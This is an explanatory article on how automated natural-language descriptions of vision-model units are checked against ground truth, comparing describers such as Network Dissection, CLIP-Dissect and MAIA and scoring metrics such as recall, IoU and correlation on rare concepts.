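# Ground-truth validation of natural-language descriptions of vision-model units

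## Vision-model units, their descriptions, and what would make a description true

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs information about it, such as the name of the object it shows. The model processes the image through many layers of simple computations. Training adjusts the numbers in these computations until the model's answers are right, so no engineer decides what each computation should detect. To learn how a model reaches its answers, researchers therefore study small parts of it one at a time and look for the images that make each part active. At first they did this by eye, but since 2017 programs have done much of the labelling. Later programs write open-ended English descriptions, such as "splashes of water" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

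Descriptions of vision-model units are easy to read but hard to check. Ground-truth validation means comparing a description with an independent fact about the unit, and much of the difficulty is in finding a fact that qualifies as ground truth.

### Units

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call such a part a unit and define it broadly as any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number, the unit's activation. Units include single neurons, single channels of a convolutional network, directions in activation space (weighted sums of many neurons), and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active at once. The definition excludes larger components such as attention heads.

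A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map. The numbers are high where the filter's pattern occurs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages the grid to get one number per image, though taking the maximum also works. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of unit 13 in a network that classifies places. This unit detects table lamps, although the training labels were only kinds of place.

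A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch through its layers. A neuron is one position in that list. It too has a value for every patch, so someone has to choose how to reduce those values to one. Oikarinen and Weng looked at neurons near the end of ViT-B/16, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs by object. Although the training labels were objects, the neurons that were easiest to describe responded to locations such as kitchens and highways.

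To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a large collection of images, the probe set, through the network and records the unit's activation for each. The few images with the highest activations are called the unit's top activations, and descriptions of the unit are based mostly on them.

### How the main describers work

Network Dissection, the earliest of the automatic methods, needs images that people have already labelled. Bau and colleagues merged several collections of these into a dataset called Broden, which labels most of its concepts pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method finds the activation level that only 0.5 per cent of positions in the channel's activation maps exceed across the whole dataset. It then enlarges each map to the size of its image, keeps the region above that level, and measures its overlap with the labelled region for every concept in Broden.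 The concept with the greatest overlap becomes the description, provided the shared area exceeds 4 per cent of the two regions' combined area. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it did not affect how networks ranked against each other. The vocabulary is a more serious limit, because a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden scores badly, however clear the concept is to a person.

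In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the fixed vocabulary with captions. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks, highlighted the active regions in each unit's top images, and asked three people per unit to describe what the regions had in common. They used these annotations to train one model to estimate how probable a phrase is given a particular set of regions, and another to estimate how probable the phrase is for any unit. Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), searches for a phrase that is probable for the unit but improbable in general, which steers it away from captions that would fit any unit. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them, a pattern that no single entry in a list of objects would capture.

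CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP instead of annotations. CLIP is an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into a common space, where a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. Oikarinen and Weng compute the CLIP similarity between every probe image and every entry in a word list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. They then compare each word's similarities across the probe images with the unit's activations on the same images, and the best-matching word becomes the description. The matching function also penalizes words that would suit many other units in the same layer. The word list is easy to replace, but the description is always an entry from the list.

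*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which returns to free-text descriptions and uses existing models without further training. It first expands the probe set with close-up crops of the regions where the unit was most active. A captioning model, BLIP, then describes each of the unit's top images, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions share into five candidate descriptions. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the network runs on all fifty. The method tends to select the candidate whose pictures activate the unit most, but its score also rewards pictures that resemble the original top images, so the images used to generate the candidates also affect which one is selected.

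*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding a unit's top images, generating new images, editing existing ones and summarising results. To work out what a neuron encodes, MAIA forms a hypothesis, writes code to test it on images it makes, reads the activations and revises the hypothesis. On the project page of the same name, the MIT CSAIL group contrasts this with one-shot labelling, such as its own earlier MILAN, which it criticises as often imprecise and limited in the inputs it covers. Later systems keep MAIA's overall design but change its components. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can write free-form code and reuse earlier results, and it runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the original MAIA used a preview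 version of GPT-4 with vision. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version for small local models, which has to conclude after 25 rounds.

| Method | What shapes the description | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Map positions in the unit's top 0.5 per cent | Broden's labels |
| MILAN | 15 top images, with the active regions marked | A captioner that learned from human annotations |
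| CLIP-Dissect | 100 top images | A word list, matched through CLIP |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Top images and crops of them, then 50 generated pictures | BLIP captions, summarised by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| MAIA | Usually top images, then pictures the agent makes | A vision-language model |

Description methods can miss a concept that is absent from the images that activate a unit most strongly. CLIP-Dissect records activations on the entire probe set, but its default setting gives zero weight to every image ranked below the top 100. *AnyBottle* gives its agent a set of exemplars before the agent runs any experiments. Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates on new images, but a concept absent from the top images is unlikely to become a candidate. MAIA could find such a concept if its agent happens to test it.

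It is practical to start with the images that activate a unit most strongly, because most probe images barely activate it and swamp a method that weights all images equally. When Oikarinen and Weng matched words to neurons by plain cosine similarity over the whole probe set, only one of the eight neurons they displayed got an adequate description. They also looked at images further down the ranking, for units they had picked for being easy to interpret. Descriptions fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent quite well, but even for these favourable cases, quite different concepts, only loosely related to the description, began to appear in the top 1 and 5 per cent. This is partly because the probe set has few images of any one high-level concept, and descriptions of colours did hold up better than descriptions of objects.

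A unit's top inputs can suggest one clear meaning on one dataset and a completely different one on another. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng cite a 2021 study that found this in neurons of BERT, a language model. FALCON, a 2023 method for describing vision-model units, partly corrects for this problem. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), FALCON also uses images that look similar to the top ones but activate the unit only weakly.

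### Claims about inputs and claims about outputs

Attach the words "dog faces" to a channel and a reader can take them in two ways. On one reading, pictures of dog faces activate the channel. On the other, activity in the channel pushes the model towards answers that have to do with dogs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng separate the two by cutting the network at the unit's layer. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x, r(x) for the activations of all other units in the layer, and g for everything the later layers do. The model's output is then

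g(a(x), r(x)).

An input-based claim is about which images make the unit's activation a large and which leave it small. An output-based claim is about how the output of g changes when the activation takes another value z while r(x) stays fixed.

A researcher can test an input-based claim without changing the network, by comparing the unit's activations on images that contain the concept with its activations on images that do not. Testing an output-based claim requires intervening on the unit, because the other units in r(x) respond to the same image and any of them could be responsible for the answer. The usual intervention is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average or a value from another image. The researcher then measures what changes downstream.

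One kind of claim can hold without the other. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) re-examines an earlier result in which removing units selective for one class appeared to hurt overall accuracy no more than removing other units. If that result is right, a clear input-based description gives little information about how much the network as a whole depends on the unit. An output-based description can also be available when no activating input is known. In work on language models, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a feature that had been considered dead because no known input activated it. A description based on the feature's output, related to gaming and players, supplied inputs that did activate it.

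All five describers produce input-based claims, including MAIA when it labels a neuron. MAIA's tools in the *AnyBottle* version generate and edit images and return activations, but none sets an activation directly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng restrict their framework to input-based claims but consider output-based claims equally important. They think an ideal account of a unit would cover both, possibly with two different descriptions. A bare label is best read as an input-based claim unless someone has intervened on the unit.

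### Where ground truth can come from

By the input-based standard, a good description lets a person predict whether an image will activate the unit strongly. Testing this requires something to compare the description with, and there are four candidates.

The firmest ground truth is a function that somebody built in. If an experimenter constructs an artificial unit that responds to a chosen concept or rule, as in the evaluation of MAIA, the right description is known before any describer runs, so a wrong answer is clearly the describer's error. This test cannot establish how well the same describer does on units that arose in training, which may not follow any rule a person would think to write down.

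A class label can also serve as a reference description. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and the neuron for "sea lion" is trained to respond to sea lions. Oikarinen and Weng used such output neurons to compare describers on a real network without human raters. However, the label gives only the intended function, and the output neurons of a classifier that makes mistakes sometimes respond to the wrong thing. Output neurons also represent whole objects or scenes, whereas many hidden units respond to textures, colours or parts. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, whose comparison of scoring methods depends on output neurons, warn that these may differ systematically from hidden neurons and that readers should not rely on those results too strongly.

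We can be certain whether a description is true mainly for units that may not be typical. For an ordinary hidden unit, the standard for judging a description has to come from people or experiments.

People can supply the ground truth by writing a reference description, as MILAN's annotators did, or by judging whether a finished description fits a set of images. Either way, they normally see the images that activate the unit most. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) object in *CoSy* that this measures agreement with images from the extreme end of the unit's range and leaves open whether the description captures what the unit does. In an example from Oikarinen and Weng, CLIP-Dissect labelled a first-layer unit "underwater", when the unit was probably responding to something closer to the colour blue. The human annotators made the same mistake, because underwater photographs are blue and nothing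 in the images they saw could separate the two ideas. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng add that many real units may have no single correct description, because they respond to several things or to a graphical pattern that has no name.

Controlled stimuli address the blue-water problem directly. A researcher makes images to fit a description and measures the unit's response. Kopf and colleagues, for example, generate images from the description and compare the unit's activation on them with its activation on ordinary photographs. Editing goes further, since it can change one thing in an image and leave the rest alone. If adding the concept raises the activation, that is causal evidence of a sort about the image's effect on the unit, but not about the network's answer.

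But the result depends heavily on the choice of stimuli. Another first-layer unit was labelled "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes. Generated images of zebras would activate it, so the test would support the wrong description. Only images that separate stripes from zebras, such as a striped shirt or a zebra without stripes, would reveal the error. The image generator may also fail to depict what the words describe; Kopf and colleagues give "white objects" as an example of an abstract phrase that causes this problem. And even if a unit responds strongly to the described concept, it may respond just as strongly to something nobody thought to generate.

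### Several concepts in one unit, one concept in several units

MILAN's developers show a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Units like this, which "activate for multiple unrelated concepts" (*How does My Model Fail?*, 2025), are called polysemantic. MILAN's description omitted the cupcakes, so it was correct for only some of the images that activate the unit, and a person relying on it would wrongly expect the unit not to respond to cupcakes. None of the four standards solves this problem by itself. Generated dog faces would confirm the description, and raters would approve it if they saw mostly images of dogs.

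Distributed representation is the converse, where one concept is spread over several units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Suppose a network has a unit for stripes, a unit for horse-like outlines and a unit for dry grass, and it recognises a zebra when all three are active. None of the units' descriptions mentions zebras, even though each description is accurate.

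Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that they had trained on scenes, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation is reversible, and a network that undoes it in the next step gives exactly the same answers as before. But when they ran Network Dissection, the rotated units matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

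## Scoring a description against everything a unit responds to

A description that fits a unit's top activations can still be wrong about other images. A unit labelled "dogs" may not respond to most pictures of dogs, and it may respond almost as strongly to cats. A fair check needs the unit's activations on images with and without the concept, and a rule for turning the comparison into a score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that researchers had been using many different rules, often without giving a reason, and that most of these rules can give a poor description the same score as a good one.

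### Two lists and a formula

NeuronEval, a framework by Oikarinen and colleagues, represents such a check as two lists of numbers and a metric, which is a formula that compares the lists and returns a score. For a probe set of n images, the activation vector a lists the unit's activation on each image, from a₁ to aₙ. The concept vector c lists the probability that each image contains the described concept, from c₁ to cₙ. The researchers rewrote the evaluations of 19 studies in this form and added some standard statistics that nobody had tried on units, which gave them 18 metrics to compare.

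The concept vector can hold existing human labels for the images, the share of raters who see the concept in each image, or another model's estimates. If a researcher generates images from the description, the prompt serves as the label. The images used for scoring should differ from those used to write the description, since otherwise a description can score well by fitting features peculiar to that set of images.

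Some metrics need yes-or-no values. The researcher then counts the unit as active on a fixed share of the images, such as those with the top 5 per cent of activations, and counts the concept as present wherever its probability is at least one half. Let A be the set of images on which the unit is active and C the set that contain the concept, and write |A| for the number of images in A. Then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

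precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Recall is the share of activating images that contain the concept. Precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. IoU is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Network Dissection's overlap score is an IoU that counts pixels instead of whole images.

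Two further metrics use the activations themselves, without a cut-off. Mean activation difference, or MAD, is

MAD = (average of a over images in C) − (average of a over all other images).

The correlation score is Pearson's correlation over the whole probe set,

correlation = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c),

where μ is the average of a list and σ its standard deviation. It is high when the unit's activation rises above its average on the same images where the concept's probability rises above its own.

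Recall and precision can swap meanings from one paper to another. NeuronEval treats the unit's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it, while other researchers treat the concept as the truth and the unit as a detector for it. For example, a 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues reported as precision what NeuronEval calls recall.

### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a probe set of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active only on the first three, so the right description is "pet". They score that description and three others.

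| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Its recall isn't lowered by the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the unit. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the unit, and its precision isn't lowered by missing the cat, which also activates it. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three alternatives.

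When a researcher shows raters a unit's top activations and asks whether a description fits, the result measures recall. The raters see only images from A, and the researcher calculates the fraction of these that contain the concept, |A ∩ C| / |A|. Because images outside A don't affect the result, raters who saw the dog, the cat and the second dog from the example would accept "animal" as readily as "pet".

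The human evaluations of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect are close to this design, but they ask about a group of images at once. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this a less precise way of asking about each image separately.

Researchers have a practical reason to use only recall, since it needs labels for just the top images, perhaps a few dozen, while most of the other metrics need labels for the whole probe set. If raters labeled the whole set for an uncommon concept, nearly every correct label would be "no", and their occasional mistakes could outnumber the images that contain the concept. As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a metric without recall's defect, but a later crowdsourced study does estimate correlation.

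### Taking labels away and adding them

A good metric should score the right description higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that alter the concept vector directly, so they can be run without knowing what the words mean.

In the missing-labels test, each image that has the concept loses its label with probability one half. This simulates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" in place of "pet". In the extra-labels test, randomly chosen images without the concept gain the label until the number of labels has roughly doubled. This simulates a description that is too broad. After each change, the researchers recomputed the unit's score and checked whether it had fallen by more than 0.001, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1. A metric passes if the score falls by more than this amount for more than 90 per cent of units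 in both tests.

They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, which included hidden units and output neurons of image classifiers, tested on ImageNet photographs and pictures of places and birds, and units of language models. They also simulated ideal units whose activity matched a concept perfectly. These concepts appeared in anywhere from half of all images to one in ten thousand. A metric had to pass on both the real and the simulated units.

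Of the 18 metrics, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, and balanced accuracy averages the agreement rates for active and inactive images. AUC is the chance that a random active image has a higher concept value than a random inactive image, with ties counted as half. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for the concept changes. The "inverse" versions swap the roles of unit and concept. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values. Cosine similarity resembles Pearson's correlation but does not subtract the averages first. WPMI, a weighted form of mutual information, is close to the score CLIP-Dissect uses to match words to units.

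The percentages below are shares of real units whose score fell, averaged over the settings.

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96 | 99 | Passes |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | Passes |
| IoU | 94 | 100 | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99 | 96 | Unclear |
| WPMI | 96 | 59 | Unclear |
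| Recall | 99 | 0 | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 | Fails |
| AUC | 95 | 59 | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88 | 60 | Fails |
| Precision | 46 | 100 | Fails |
| Inverse AUC | 53 | 100 | Fails |
| MAD | 60 | 99 | Fails |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64 | 100 | Fails |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | 80 | 60 | Fails |
| Spearman correlation | 64 | 49 | Fails |
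| Accuracy | 24 | 70 | Fails |

Five metrics pass, but not all of them are distinct choices. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank descriptions in the same order. Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting each list's mean. Results are mixed for WPMI and inverse AUPRC. WPMI passes on simulated units but not on real ones, probably because of its settings, and inverse AUPRC fails only when an ideal unit is active on about half of all images.

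Recall had the most extreme result, as doubling the labels did not lower it for any unit. Adding labels can never lower recall, because an extra label on an active image raises it and an extra label on an inactive image has no effect. Precision has the opposite weakness, since deleting labels at random does not change it on average.

MILAN's description of the dog-and-cupcake unit is too narrow, an error that precision would not detect. "Grass" would be too broad for the unit that responds only when animals are nearby, but it would still score well on recall.

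A random half of the dog pictures is arguably not a real concept, and actual mistakes may look more like "terrier" for "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on the output layer of ViT-B/16 with narrower and broader concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. The five passing metrics still passed, and some failing metrics did better than before. AUC detected the broader concept for 52 per cent of units, compared with 17 per cent when the extra labels were random, but this is still far below 90 per cent. The overall pattern was the same when they varied how many labels they removed or added.

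In evaluations with generated images, the prompt supplies labels for the generated pictures, while the ordinary photographs in the comparison set count as lacking the concept, even though some contain it. The concept vector is therefore missing labels. CoSy, which uses this design, scores descriptions with MAD and inverse AUC. Missing labels barely affect either metric, so both suit such data, but for the same reason neither can detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023.

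### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures have the same cause, which is easiest to see with an ideal unit. If the unit is active on exactly the images that contain a concept, which make up a fraction γ of the probe set, every metric starts at its best value.

Removing half of the concept's labels makes the unit and the labels disagree on γ/2 of the images, so accuracy falls by γ/2. If the concept occurs in one image in ten thousand, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99995, because nearly all the images lack the concept and leave the unit inactive both before and after the change.

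MAD fails for a similar reason. The images that keep their labels all activate the unit, so the first of the two averages stays the same. The images that lost their labels move into the second average, but they raise it only slightly because they are a handful among thousands.

Doubling the labels barely lowers AUC when the concept is rare. AUC compares active images with inactive ones, and only a fraction γ/(1 − γ) of the inactive images gain a label. In simulation, AUC fell by an average of 0.084 when the concept occurred in one in ten images and by 0.0008 when it occurred in one in a thousand. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC all detected the doubled labels every time when the concept occurred in one in ten images, but never when it occurred in one in ten thousand.

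F1 and IoU avoid the problem because they exclude images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. Removing half the labels lowers recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1, so F1 is 2/3 and IoU is 1/2, however rare the concept is.

This matters because many units are active on few images, and sparse autoencoders are trained to produce such features. Researchers seldom know in advance how rare a unit's concept will be, so a metric that works only for common concepts may fail without warning on the units of most interest.

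### Top-and-random sampling

Since labelling a whole probe set is expensive, some researchers score a description on a small sample that mixes top-activating images with random ones. Bills and colleagues used similar samples in 2023 to score descriptions of language-model neurons. The random images are meant to catch descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method with 25 images from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. Using Pearson's correlation, they detected doubled labels for only 60 per cent of real units, compared with nearly all of them on the full probe set.

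An ideal unit whose concept occurs in 1 per cent of images shows why. Doubling the labels puts a false label on another 1 per cent of images. The top images are unaffected, since they all had the label already. The chance that none of the 25 random images carries a false label is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent, so the score can fall in only about 22 per cent of trials. In the simulations it fell in 22.6 per cent of trials, and in 2.7 per cent for a concept that occurs in one image in a thousand.

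So a sample like this often reduces to the top images plus a set of easy negatives, and the score behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for language-model descriptions that had scored very well on top-and-random samples. A researcher can correct for oversampling the top images by weighting each random image in proportion to the number of images it represents. But the random part must still be large enough to include some images with the concept, because weighting can't make up for cases missing from the sample.

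In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the language part of a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and answers in words. They looked for features related to spatial relations. GPT-4o-mini described each feature in one sentence, using up to five of its top-activating samples. To validate the description, they asked the model to separate held-out positive samples, apparently from the same top-activating pool, from randomly drawn negatives. They scored the result with F1, which they treat as a lightweight proxy for confidence in the description. A feature described as active for "facing direction relations" scored 0.8.

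F1 passes both label tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues ran them on a full probe set, not on a top-and-random sample, where the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a feature is active on one image in a thousand, and its description fits all of those images and nine others in every thousand. Over the whole probe set, recall is 1, precision is 0.1 and F1 is 0.18. In a sample of five top images and five random ones, there is about a 95 per cent chance that no random image fits the description, in which case F1 is 1. The 0.8 for "facing direction" shows that a model can use the description to tell strongly activating samples from unrelated ones, but it is little evidence of how often objects face some direction while the feature stays inactive.

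*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extends the work by the same seven researchers. They again wrote descriptions from top-activating samples with GPT-4o-mini and scored them by F1 on a held-out classification task. They show the same "facing direction" feature with the same score, which suggests the procedure had not changed. They use the descriptions as a qualitative check and base their main claims on interventions, so the weakness affects the labels more than the paper's central results.

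### Comparing metrics on units with a known answer

The label tests detect a particular defect, but they do not measure how well a metric picks out the right description from a long list of real candidates. To measure this, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concepts they knew, mostly output neurons. They scored every unit against every concept in a list, ranked all the pairs by score, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest. They summarised each ranking with AUPRC, which is also one of the metrics being compared. A value of 1 means every correct pair outranked every incorrect one, and random scores give a value near 0.

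The comparison covered five models and four datasets, including both images and text. Some metrics have adjustable settings, such as the share of images that count as active. The researchers chose these settings using a random 5 per cent of the units, then tested the metrics on the rest.

Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.814. Recall scored 0.672. Correlation fell to 0.661 when it was computed on top-and-random samples instead of the full data. Spearman correlation scored only 0.085, because its ranks depend mostly on how the thousands of irrelevant images happen to be ordered.

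The metrics that passed the label tests took all the top places, though sometimes by small margins. Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, scored 0.804, just behind F1. The clearer pattern is that metrics using the full range of activations tend to beat those that only classify a unit as active or inactive. Using a cut-off discards information, and no single cut-off suits every unit. Correlation also has the practical advantage of not needing a cut-off, since an ordinary hidden unit has no known answer on which to tune one.

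The earlier caution about output neurons also applies to this ranking. The finding that the label tests fail is more certain, because the failures follow from the arithmetic of rare concepts and do not depend on the kind of unit.

A reliable metric must pass the label tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passed both tests and came second on known units. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 1 to every activation of a set of units in a bird classifier. This change doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. Every other metric gave the same results as before, but the AUPRC for cosine similarity fell from about 0.90 to 0.04, according to the results table (the accompanying text gives different figures for an equally drastic fall). A high average activation makes a unit look similar to any concept that is nearly always present.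 Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first, so it is the safer of the two.

Even the best metric depends on the labels in its concept vector. If a model supplies those labels and cannot recognise the concept, the score reflects the model's mistakes as well as the description's.

### Whether a description holds on other images

A probe set is a sample, so a score computed on it only estimates the score over all images of the same kind. The error in that estimate matters more when a describer searches a long list of candidate descriptions, because a wrong one may fit the sample well by luck.

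Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) point out in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* that describing a unit reverses the usual machine learning problem. One searches for a concept that matches part of a network on a probe set, rather than a network that matches a concept on a training set. Statisticians' existing theorems about how well a trained network will do on new data can therefore be adapted to descriptions.

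Their guarantee starts with a margin of error r(δ) for a single description, chosen so that the measured score differs from the true score by r(δ) or more with probability at most δ. For a list of |C| candidates, they replace δ with δ/|C|. The chances of error then add up to at most δ, so all the measured scores lie within their margins at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If s is the true score, ĉ the description that won on the probe set and c* the best description on the list, it follows that

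s(ĉ) ≥ s(c*) − 2r(δ/|C|).

The factor of 2 allows for the possibility that chance raised the winner's score by one margin and lowered the best candidate's by another. The result holds only if the list of candidates is finite and the probe images are drawn independently from the population of interest.

For accuracy the margin is

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 50,000 probe images, 20,000 candidate words and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 0.012, so the winner's true accuracy is within 0.024 of the best on the list. Other metrics use the same formula with a smaller number in place of n. For recall it is the number of images that activate the unit, and for precision the number that contain the concept. (Yan and colleagues swap these two names.) If the concept occurs in one image in a thousand, precision is estimated from only 50 of the 50,000 images, and the margin grows to 0.37,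 which makes the guarantee almost worthless.

Simulations with 1,000 random datasets supported this. Estimates of accuracy converged fastest for both a common and a rare concept. For the rare concept, estimates of precision and what NeuronEval calls inverse AUC were much worse than estimates of recall and IoU.

Accuracy has the most dependable estimate of any metric, but it is also one of the worst in the label tests. For a unit that is active on one image in a thousand, a description that fits no image has an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, and a researcher can measure that figure very precisely. A tight margin only means that the score would be similar on a new sample, so researchers have to choose the metric before they consider how precisely they can estimate it.

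Yan and colleagues found no simple formula for the margin for correlation, the metric with the best record in NeuronEval, so they measured its error on synthetic data and ImageNet photographs instead. For most metrics, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many images. Sample size can also change the label. When they ran CLIP-Dissect on probe sets of 100 to 50,000 images, one neuron's label varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

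A researcher who wants to know how shaky a particular description is can use their second procedure, which works with any describer that picks from a list:

1. Draw images at random from the probe set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the describer on the new set and record the concept it picks.
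3. Repeat this many times (Yan and colleagues used 100 runs) and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, collect concepts until together they account for a chosen share of the runs, such as 95 in 100.

The procedure outputs a short list of plausible descriptions instead of one. Although it involves a hundred runs, the network has to process the images only once, which limits the extra computation. For CLIP-Dissect on one network, it added about 30 per cent to the running time.

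Yan and colleagues applied it to two describers on three image classifiers. The table gives the average share of runs won by a unit's most frequent concept, followed by the average number of concepts needed to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

| Describer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 67%, 3.1 concepts | 51%, 5.9 concepts | 54%, 5.6 concepts |
| Network Dissection | 79%, 2.1 concepts | 91%, 1.3 concepts | 28%, 7.0 concepts |

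A single label from CLIP-Dissect would thus have been different in a third to a half of the runs. Some of the alternative labels may be near-synonyms that count as separate concepts, so the table probably overstates the disagreement in meaning. Network Dissection was steadier than CLIP-Dissect on two of the classifiers but far less steady on the third, so a describer's stability depends on the classifier.

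Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the short list contains the right concept. The bound requires the right concept to be among the candidates and its true score to exceed every other candidate's by some gap. A larger gap or a larger probe set makes an error in any one run less likely. However, nobody knows the gap for an ordinary hidden unit. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original images and share any quirks of that collection.

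In their opening example, a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a describer labels one of its neurons "lung opacity" when the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If every cloudy lung in the probe set comes from that hospital, every resampled set will have the same flaw, and "lung opacity" may score highest in all hundred runs. More X-rays from the same source would shrink the margin of error without correcting the label. As with zebras and stripes, only images that show one feature without the other would reveal the mistake.

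## Units whose function is known in advance

In the X-ray example, nobody has an independent record of what the neuron responds to. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing describers on units whose function they already know. The output neurons of a classifier are the most readily available examples. Researchers can also build artificial units, called planted neurons, that follow a rule they choose, or train a network to learn a particular behavior. It is harder to tell whether a describer that does well on these units will also do well on ordinary hidden units.

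### Output neurons and their class names

A describer will rarely return a class name word for word, so researchers need a way to measure how close an answer like "seal" comes to "sea lion". They use a text encoder, a model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the embedding of the description and v the embedding of the class name, the score for one neuron is the cosine of the angle between them:

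cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. A describer's overall score is the average over the output neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng introduced these scores with CLIP-Dissect, and developers still use them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own describer, SIEVE, with six others, scoring each with CLIP's text encoder and with MPNet, a language model that researchers often use to compare sentences. The table gives the results for the last layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. WWW is a 2024 describer that also takes into account where in an image a unit responds and how much that unit contributes to the prediction.

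| Describer | Source of words | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Captions from the web | 0.703 | 0.219 |
| MILAN | Its own captioner | 0.719 | 0.309 |
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.707 | 0.326 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.760 | 0.437 |
| WWW | Broden | 0.779 | 0.433 |
| WWW | 3,000 common words | 0.771 | 0.446 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.794 | 0.454 |
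| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.787 | 0.446 |
| SIEVE | Broden | 0.785 | 0.445 |
| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 0.791 | 0.455 |

MILAN, Network Dissection and FALCON score clearly lower than the rest. CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE both choose their words by CLIP similarity, so scoring with a CLIP encoder might favor them because of shared quirks. But both also score near the top with MPNet, which neither method uses, so shared quirks probably don't explain their lead.

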